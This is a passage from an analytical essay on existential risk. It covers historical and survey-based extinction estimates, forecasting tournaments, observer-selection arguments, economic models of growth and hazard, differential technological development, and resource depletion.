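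A short record can also make the danger look larger than it is. Baum describes a common rule for events that have not happened in *n* years, which sets their yearly probability at 1/(3*n*). Based on 200,000 years of human survival, the rule puts the yearly probability of natural extinction at about two in a million. Based on the 77 years of nuclear weapons up to 2022, it puts the probability of extinction from them at about four in a thousand. Baum says that such reasoning has influenced several studies that rank human-made risks far above natural ones. But the nuclear figure is higher only because the record is shorter, and the rule gives the same figure for any technology of the same age, including the microwave oven, which was invented in 1945.

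Survivorship bias also distorts estimates of the risk, because nobody observes a history that left no survivors. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model in which a catastrophe has probability *P* and humans survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the proportion with a past catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is one half and *Q* is one in ten, the catastrophe happens in half of all histories but in only 9 per cent of those that still contain people. People who estimated the danger from their own past would therefore greatly underestimate it.

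The bias is large only for events that kill everyone or nearly everyone, because they leave few or no people to observe them. If 99 nuclear wars in 100 left survivors, the 9 per cent would become 49.7 per cent, with almost no distortion. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fair evidence about the chance of *nuclear war*, though the record is short.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the same bias could have distorted their 200,000-year record. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as acquiring language or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step can happen by chance at any time, the upper bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. If humans usually died out within a thousand years, the few who reached science would have done so quickly and would see only a short history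 behind them. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

The reassurance fails if science takes a fixed 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then look back on at least that much human history, however high the risk of extinction had been. They find a fixed timescale implausible because the timing seems to have varied widely. Some African communities made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia.

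How much evidence the bias removes is less clear for the years since 1945. Suppose there were a thousand planets with no risk of extinction and a thousand with a 1 per cent yearly risk. After 81 years, people would remain on all of the safe planets and on about 440 of the others. An inhabitant who knew only that her planet had survived could conclude that it was more than twice as likely to be safe as not. Or she could reason that she would have found herself alive in either case, and keep the odds even. Either way, her planet's survival is at most weak evidence that it is safe.

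Survivorship bias is therefore a reason for giving less weight to survival, but not for thinking the danger is high, because people in a safe world would have the same unbroken record. Learning more requires evidence that would exist however deadly the danger was. Such evidence exists for some cosmic disasters. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy whole planets. If these were frequent, observers would expect to be on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. From this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters strike at most once in a billion years. No comparable check exists for human-made dangers, because astronomers know of no other civilisations to compare with ours.

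### Near misses

Unlike an extinction, a near miss leaves people alive to record it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if just one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, Kennedy's odds would put the extinction risk for that year at more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and Kennedy's odds were an impression formed under great strain, but the comparison shows that even a small chance of a nuclear war causing extinction could push the risk above the natural rate.

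Baum adds cases in which natural events nearly contributed to a conflict. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning station in Alaska, and the military suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming the station before an attack. Between 1990 and 2018, asteroids entering the atmosphere prompted a military reaction of some kind seven times, or about once every four years.

Estimating the risk of war from such a count requires multiplying it by the chance that an alarm leads to a launch. If that chance were 1 in 100, the asteroid incidents alone would cause a nuclear war about every 400 years. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would cause one about every 400,000 years. We can't tell from the incidents which figure is closer to the truth, and a long list of harmless false alarms could equally be a sign that the safeguards work. Near misses are better evidence that a disaster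 could happen than of how likely it is.

### The historical rate of catastrophes

The record is fuller for disasters that killed many people but left plenty of survivors. Since 1500, about eleven events have each killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Such events have occurred at a rate of about 2 per cent a year, ten times the rate given earlier for events that kill a tenth of humanity.

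This record offers little support for the idea that the world has become more dangerous. Such catastrophes look more frequent between 1850 and 1950 than before, but that may be because people kept better records. Since the 1950s they have been noticeably less frequent. Better food production and storage have probably reduced famine permanently, whereas the decline in major wars may owe more to American dominance, which might not last. People have also introduced many new technologies over these five centuries, and none has by itself caused a catastrophe on this scale.

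The trend cannot hold all the way to extinction. If each tenfold rise in the proportion killed continued to make an event ten times rarer, an event that killed everyone would have a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, and humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been e⁻⁴⁰, or practically zero. The trend must break down somewhere between the worst disasters in history and extinction, but nobody knows where, because no disaster has been in that range.

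### Estimates of the present risk

Past events cannot settle whether the risk is higher now, so most estimates of the present risk are based on people's judgement. Ord's estimate of one in six is one person's judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list its main parts as one in ten for AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000. He offers these numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

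Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) produced a similar total. They asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophe for their best guesses about disasters before 2100, and the median chance of human extinction was 19 per cent. For individual causes, the medians were 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not report the number of respondents. People who attend such a conference are also likely to think the danger is serious. Ord's figure is not independent confirmation, since he worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom.

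The most systematic attempt so far to forecast existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on the dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate.

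The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Projecting the historical rate over the same 78 years gives about 14 per cent, so neither forecast was far from the historical rate. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction, which the experts put at 6 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent, and the widest gap was over AI.

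The following table converts these estimates into constant yearly rates so they can be compared with the natural ceilings. Ord's figure includes existential catastrophes that leave survivors, while the others cover only extinction.

| Estimate | As stated | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural ceiling, two-million-year record | | 1 in 870,000 |
| Natural ceiling, modest confidence | | 1 in 87,000 |
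| Natural ceiling, near certainty | | 1 in 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 per century | 1 in 550 |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 1 in 440 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither of the two groups in the tournament had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, knowing that nobody would check their long-range forecasts any time soon. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to do so for the others, which could reflect a general outlook as much as knowledge of pathogens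 or missiles.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes a particular interest in existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

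By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The typical individual forecaster was less accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

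The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The AI results weaken the superforecasters' low estimate to the extent that they based it on expecting slow progress. However, a forecaster who expected AI to take longer to win a mathematics medal could still be right that it will not cause human extinction.

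### The case against the numbers

Sceptics mainly object that the estimates differ too much to be useful. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, one in thirty per century, is more than 200 times the figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie got by extrapolating from past attacks.

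The wording of the question can also greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Percentages may push people towards high numbers, and examples like lightning may push them towards low ones. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, but the institute did not test this.

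titotal adds that people often confuse modesty with a moderate number. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel it would be arrogant to give an eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years less than a 5 per cent chance, when the real figure is nearer 1 in 14,000. Estimates also spread through a small community. If a well-known thinker says 5 per cent, others may settle near it, and their agreement then looks like independent support.

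Forecasters normally start with similar past cases, but there are no past extinctions of technological species. Smaller events are a poor substitute. titotal extrapolated from the death tolls of some 13,000 terrorist attacks to the death of everyone on Earth and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over fifty years, but told readers not to take the number seriously. The death tolls in the data spanned a factor of a thousand, and the extrapolation extended that range by a further factor of ten million.

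Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims and found no single best method. They rated purely statistical arguments very low for rigour, including the Doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our place in the sequence of human lives. They also found that researchers often keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. They recommend improving the methods, for instance by questioning experts in structured rounds and having them revise their answers, whereas titotal thinks the numbers are more likely to confuse than to inform.

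Another objection is that the power to destroy is different from the probability that anyone will use it. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at their peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, but this doesn't mean that war became less likely in the same proportion. titotal gives the example of a technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could in theory use to steer one towards the Earth. Some people think it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 in 10,000 per century, but very few people want to kill everyone, and those few would need hundreds of others to help them with an expensive space mission.

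Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe, even with a terrible weapon. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. By one estimate, epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, and still left survivors. One group of climate modellers thinks a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. About three billion would survive, and another group predicts much milder effects.

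Experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed more about whether an engineered pandemic would cause extinction than about whether one would happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to calculate that experts gave such a pandemic a 3.9 per cent chance of causing extinction if it happened, against 0.2 per cent for superforecasters. That is about a twentyfold difference, whereas the two groups' yearly estimates for the pandemic itself differed about sevenfold.

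### Higher, but by an unknown amount

These objections seriously weaken the case for any particular figure. Ord's estimate of one in six may be right, but neither history nor the surveys can confirm it, and a reasonable person could think the risk is ten or a hundred times lower.

The claim that the risk of extinction has risen is much easier to defend, because the natural risk is so low. It is at most 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent per century. Even if technology had eliminated every natural threat, it could not have reduced the risk by more than that. So anyone who denies that the risk has risen must be confident that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, AI and any other technology invented in the next hundred years together have no more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species. The superforecasters, the most optimistic group in the tournament, put the chance by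 2100 at ten times that.

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody can estimate these risks to within a factor of a thousand. Someone who accepts that argument has little basis for insisting that the total risk is under 0.1 per cent, although a person can be confident that something is very unlikely without having a precise number for it.

The comparison is with the centuries before nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show that the risk is higher now than it was in 1962. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 over the coming century and attributes most of his total to engineered pandemics and AI. The danger from existing weapons might be no greater than it was during the Cold War. The case that the present is unusually dangerous even for the nuclear age therefore depends mainly on forecasts about technologies that are still developing.

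## How long the window may last

Estimates of the window's length range from about ten years to several centuries. Much of the gap comes from using different events to mark the window's start and end.

### Dates and lengths

Ord limits the window to a few centuries from 1945 because a civilisation could not expect to survive such a high risk for longer, so the limit depends on how high the risk is. At his estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of getting through another five centuries without a catastrophe, so a window that long would not be surprising. At the superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 7,800 a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 5,400 years, about as long as recorded history.

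Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, also expects the window to last a few centuries, but for a different reason. In a 2022 comment that EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes, he wrote that the rate of catastrophe probably approaches zero within that time if civilisation survives. He expects protections such as cheap and ubiquitous detection of pathogens to arrive by then. His estimate depends on how long defences take to build, so it would be the same whether the danger in the meantime was large or small.

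Shovelain and Turchin based their "dangerous decade" on how quickly access to powerful technology spreads. They pointed to the falling price of equipment and to enrolment in machine-learning courses, which they said had grown about tenfold a year since 2015. They compared this to the spread of computer viruses, which went from about one new virus a year to about a thousand a year during the 1980s. That is a fair example of how fast a harmful skill can spread, but computing survived, partly because people wrote antivirus software and kept backups. The dangerous decade assumes that nobody does anything equivalent.

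*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) puts the start later, in about 2037 or 2038. Matt Clancy, an economist who wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses "time of perils" for biological dangers only. The period begins when small groups or even individuals become able to engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones, causing a sudden jump in the yearly risk. He derived the start date from forecasts in the Persuasion Tournament. In his model, the danger lasts until civilisation changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, for instance through transformative AI. He gives such a change a 2 per cent chance each year, so the average wait is fifty years.

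The same forecasts also suggest that the risk will peak. The biosecurity experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 per cent of humanity is 0.18 per cent until 2030, 0.35 per cent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 per cent later in the century. But there were only 14 of these experts, and Clancy calls the evidence weak because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of individual answers.

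| Estimate | Opens | Lasts | What it times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1945 | a few centuries at most | the presence of weapons that could end civilisation |
| Shulman | no date given | a few more centuries | the wait for defences |
| Shovelain and Turchin | perhaps the 2020s | about a decade | the spread of access, with no defence |
| Clancy | about 2037 | fifty years on average | access to engineered viruses, until civilisation changes radically |

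All four could be right. A window that opened in 1945 might become far more dangerous in the 2030s, as access spreads, and close in the 2200s, once the last defences are in place. The decade would then be the period when the danger rises fastest, and the centuries would be the length of the whole window. It still matters which of them a government plans for. If most of the danger falls within ten years, only defences that people can build quickly would help, whereas a danger that lasts three centuries calls for institutions that can outlive their founders.

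### Estimates from our position in time

Some estimates use no information about weapons or defences. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. He assumed that an observer encounters it at a random moment in its life, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the moment falls in the middle half. A quarter of the life has passed when that half begins, leaving three times as much to come, and three quarters have passed when it ends, leaving a third as much. So with 50 per cent confidence, the future will be between one third and three times as long as the past. With 95 per cent confidence, it will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long.

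Gott had applied this rule to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. Under the rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down after 20.

A window that opened in 1945 is now 81 years old. The rule gives it an even chance of closing between 27 and 243 years from now (2053 to 2269), and 95 per cent confidence that it will close between two and 3,159 years from now. The chance that it stays open for at least another *Y* years is 81/(81 + *Y*), or about 7 per cent for another thousand years. These estimates don't distinguish between the window closing because humanity has become safe and closing because humanity has died out.

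The main objection to Gott's rule is that people are rarely random observers, because they usually know other things about what they are observing. By the rule, a woman of fifty has a one in three chance of living to 150, but we know from other people's lifespans that her chance is far lower. A physicist who applied the rule in July 1946 would have been 97.5 per cent confident that the window would close by 1985. Gott's defenders can reply that a few observers have to be early, and that the rule works for the great majority of observers spread evenly over the window. But the physicist had good reason to think he was one of the early ones, because he knew that the first nuclear test had taken place only a year before and that physicists had just begun to work out what else the discovery made possible.

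The Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies similar reasoning to birth order. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that these seem equally likely at first. A person picked at random is a thousand times more likely to be number 117 billion if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion, so the odds shift to a thousand to one in favour of the smaller total. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the remaining 83 billion births would take about 640 years.

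Critics answer that a world with 200 trillion people also offers a thousand times as many chances of being born. Anyone who counts their own existence as evidence should therefore favour the larger total by a factor of a thousand, which cancels the shift. Philosophers disagree about whether to count it, since doing so would make people nearly certain that the universe is crowded without any astronomical evidence. If the Doomsday argument does work, it makes the hopeful half of the window claim improbable, because a long and safe future after a dangerous century or two would put everyone alive now among the very first people ever to live. The argument does not provide an estimate of how long the danger lasts.

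### How wealth could end the danger

The pace of technological progress is a better guide, since it affects both how soon the dangers arrive and how soon the defences do. The most developed analysis is by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Some levels are dangerous and others are safer, and civilisation passes through them in a fixed order. The time spent at each level is shorter when progress is faster, so the area under the hazard curve is

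cumulative hazard = ∫ (hazard rate at level *A* ÷ speed of progress at level *A*) d*A*

Suppose civilisation must pass through two stages before it is safe, the first with a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year and the second with 0.3 per cent. If each stage lasts fifty years, the area under the hazard curve is 0.2 and the cumulative risk is 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the cumulative risk is 9.5 per cent. In year thirty, however, people in the faster world face three times the yearly risk of those in the slower one, and they could easily conclude that the haste was a mistake.

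This simple version assumes that safety lies ahead without giving any reason why it should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a choice. Society can consume everything its technology allows, or it can give some of it up for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. If *x* is the fraction it consumes, consumption is *A* × *x*, and the hazard rate is

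hazard rate = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

The exponent α determines how much danger new technology brings, and β determines how much giving up consumption reduces it. In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes the whole gain, the hazard rate doubles too. If society instead holds consumption steady and puts the whole gain into safety, the share it consumes, *x*, falls to one half, and the hazard rate falls to half its earlier level (2 × ¼). When β is no larger than α, putting the whole gain into safety does not lower the hazard rate, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

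Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider a planner who weighs today's consumption against the chance of losing the future. While people are poor, every bit of consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is worth less, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the danger grows with technology. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday adds less to their lives, while life itself becomes more valuable. At some point the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and then gives up more and more. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve on which pollution rises and later falls as a country grows rich.

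Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. In this model, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow because the cumulative hazard still grows without limit. Below 1, people still value extra consumption so much that the planner tolerates a constant level of danger for ever.

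Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and began their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose the other inputs so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year now and starts to fall around 2049. This gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. The hazard rate falls slowly after its peak, returning to today's level only around 2150 and halving about every 170 years in the long run. About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, so such a window would last for centuries even though the hazard rate starts to fall within a generation.

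Some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. Clancy cites work showing that health takes a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters.

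### When faster growth lowers the risk

In the model, speeding up progress lowers cumulative risk if the danger comes from existing technologies, all technologies speed up together, survival is possible at all, and policy responds sensibly. Society then spends less time at each dangerous level and reaches the wealthy, cautious stage sooner. The prospect of a richer future also gives the planner more to protect, and so more reason to be careful today. The gain can be small, however. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise the chance of survival from about 65 per cent by only 0.7 of a percentage point.

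If catastrophe is certain in the long run, a temporary acceleration of technological progress cannot prevent it and may bring it sooner, though a permanent acceleration might make survival possible. A brief rise in technology is harmful if later growth does not build on it and it comes before society has begun spending on safety, because it adds danger without making the safer future arrive sooner.

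Uneven progress can be worse. In one example, protective policies and tools improve at a rate that research into dangerous technologies does not affect. They multiply the danger by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If dangerous technology grows as the square root of time, the area under the hazard curve is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows as time to the power 1.5, the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

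The result also changes when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them (a step risk). Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time each advance takes, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes haste safe in more cases, but only on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses can do this, unlike protective equipment, which every laboratory needs separately.

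The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took the paper to mean that danger is something to outrun. Yet it quotes a passage from the paper saying that the safest growth rate may be finite when faster experimentation makes each advance riskier, so growing faster than that rate would increase the risk.

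The weakest assumption is that a planner sets policy. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that they will do so however rich they are. If they could solve that problem, they could have low risk and high consumption at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also acknowledges that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from starting to fall. The nuclear arms race supports Shulman's objection, since the United States was the richest country in the world throughout it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. The argument that growth itself will close the window therefore depends on governments eventually cooperating.

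### Stagnation

A halt in technological progress can prolong the window. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that a long stagnation is a real possibility. New ideas are getting harder to find, so sustaining the pace of progress has taken more and more researchers, and the world's population will probably start to shrink later this century. If progress stopped after engineered pathogens had become easy to make but before anyone had a good defence against them, humanity would remain at that level of danger until progress resumed, which might take many centuries.

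Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if technology stops for good, the hazard rate stays where it is, and any constant hazard rate eventually brings a catastrophe. Growth that slows without stopping can have the same effect. With the inputs of their simulation, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. They also imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower then, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and after enough repetitions one of them would go wrong.

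But "in the end" may be a long time. At an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent after about 690 years. A ten-year halt at that rate would lower the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, roughly as much as the ten-year leap would raise it.

The danger of a halt also depends on when it comes. A halt that kept AI and engineered pathogens from becoming more dangerous would avoid much of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates. His figure for nuclear war alone adds up to only 1 per cent over a thousand years. On his figures, a halt would be worse after the new dangers have arrived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that where catastrophe is unavoidable, a civilisation that stagnates early, at a low level of technology, may have a much longer life expectancy than one that keeps advancing. MacAskill's argument applies most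 strongly to a stagnation that begins some decades from now, and is a much weaker reason to hurry today.

### Protective technologies first

Changing the order in which technologies arrive avoids part of this dilemma. In 2002, Bostrom proposed trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development.

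Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in 2040 and a defence against it in 2060, with an annual risk of 0.5 per cent in between. The cumulative risk is 9.5 per cent. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the gap, and therefore the risk, unchanged. Bringing only the defence forward by five years cuts the risk to 7.2 per cent, as does delaying only the dangerous technology by five years. Doubling the pace of all research from 2026 would shrink the gap to ten years and the risk to 4.9 per cent. But that would be an enormous undertaking, whereas a single government could pay to speed up a vaccine programme by five years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also think that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce the risk more than changing the pace of all research.

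The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do this. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". He observed that military secrecy had never kept a technique out of other hands for more than about half a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years might be valuable now, if advanced AI arrives soon and helps to build the defences. In the example above, a head start of half a decade removed about a quarter of the risk. Von Neumann's observation rules out permanently separating good techniques from bad, but the proposal does not require that.

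Extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to a company developing advanced AI. Slowing down alone only prolongs exposure to the company's existing models. Any benefit has to come from safety research done in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of that research removes. In Gan's scenario, the risk from the final model would be about 57 times a regulator's monthly limit. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, the risk would halve every 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, doing the safety research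 first can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. The percentages are illustrative because the inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### The price of a year's delay

Slowing science down also deprives people of cures and higher incomes. Clancy's model compares those losses with the danger avoided. He imagines pausing science for one year, which would delay both the time of perils and every benefit of science by a year.

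He introduces the calculation with the example of a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the yearly chance of dying from an engineered virus is *d*, the expected loss is 2*d* lives, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through longer life. The expected loss equals the benefit when *d* is about 0.2 per cent.

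In the full model, which covers the whole world's population, a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person, 20 to become a technology and another 54 to spread. The break-even danger is then about 0.15 per cent a year. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of humanity in 2021, so science would have to cause an additional disaster about 1.5 times as deadly every year before pausing it was worthwhile.

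The tournament's forecasts are far below that. The superforecasters' answers imply that the time of perils would raise each person's yearly chance of dying by 0.0021 percentage points, and the biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385. Clancy finds that without a time of perils, a dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The figure falls to 326 using the superforecasters' estimate of the danger and to 239 using the experts'.

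The starting date has little effect on the returns. Under Clancy's formula, they would be only about 5 per cent lower if the perils began at once instead of in 15 years, even with the experts' forecasts. The additional year of danger would threaten 15 more years of people's lives, but the benefits would stay almost the same because they arrive decades later in either case.

These results leave out extinction, and including it can reverse them. The experts' forecasts put the yearly risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.0228 per cent once the perils begin, about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of the model, the experts' figure makes speeding up science a mistake for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of the world's present wellbeing, and the superforecasters' figure makes that threshold vastly higher. Clancy leans towards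 the superforecasters but does not claim the expertise to settle which group is right.

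## Resource exhaustion and collapse

A civilisation could run short of the fuel and metal it needs before it finishes building its protections. Depletion could lengthen a window of vulnerability by slowing work on protective technology, causing conflict, and leaving survivors of a collapse without the easily reached fuels and ores they would need to rebuild.

Resource exhaustion slows research by making energy harder to obtain. Companies use the best deposits first, so a fuel's energy return, the energy it yields for each unit of energy used to get it, tends to fall over time. *What future for the Anthropocene* (2015) notes that better technology can reverse the fall for a while. At a return of 20 to 1, a society uses 5 per cent of its energy to get more and keeps 95 per cent for everything else, including research. At 5 to 1 it keeps 80 per cent, and at 2 to 1 only half. The loss is therefore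 small until returns are very low, and a government that cared about vaccines could protect their funding.

The link between depletion and conflict is harder to measure. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. But countries usually buy the resources they lack, and nobody has a good estimate of how much depletion raises the risk of nuclear war. If depletion does cause conflict, it would raise the hazard rate, and it would also delay defences because hostile governments share less research.

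### The cost of a delay

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year and the window would close in a hundred years if resources were plentiful. If depletion delays the closing by 200 years, a civilisation that survives the first hundred faces a further risk of 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent, and the total risk rises from 9.5 to 26 per cent. But shortages may also slow the dangerous technologies and so lower the hazard rate. The table shows the total risk if the rate is lower throughout the longer window.

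| Length of window | Hazard rate | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1% a year | 9.5% |
| 300 years | 0.1% a year | 26% |
| 300 years | 0.05% a year | 14% |
| 300 years | 0.033% a year | 9.5% |
| 300 years | 0.025% a year | 7.2% |

The delay makes the window three times as long, so it does no harm overall if the hazard rate falls to a third. Whether it would fall that far depends on which technologies need the scarce materials. Higher copper prices would not remove existing nuclear warheads. Engineering a virus takes a laboratory but little fuel or metal, while the defences against it, such as vaccine factories and better ventilation in every building, need a lot of both. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, so shortages might delay it more. But much of the danger from AI is a step risk, which a delay reduces only if people use the time to prepare.

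### Evidence of depletion

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known forecast of resource exhaustion. They used a computer model, World3, to simulate how population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources affect one another. They concluded that if economic growth continued, food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline within the twenty-first century. "Collapse" in this model means a steep fall in output and population, but it need not end industrial civilisation.

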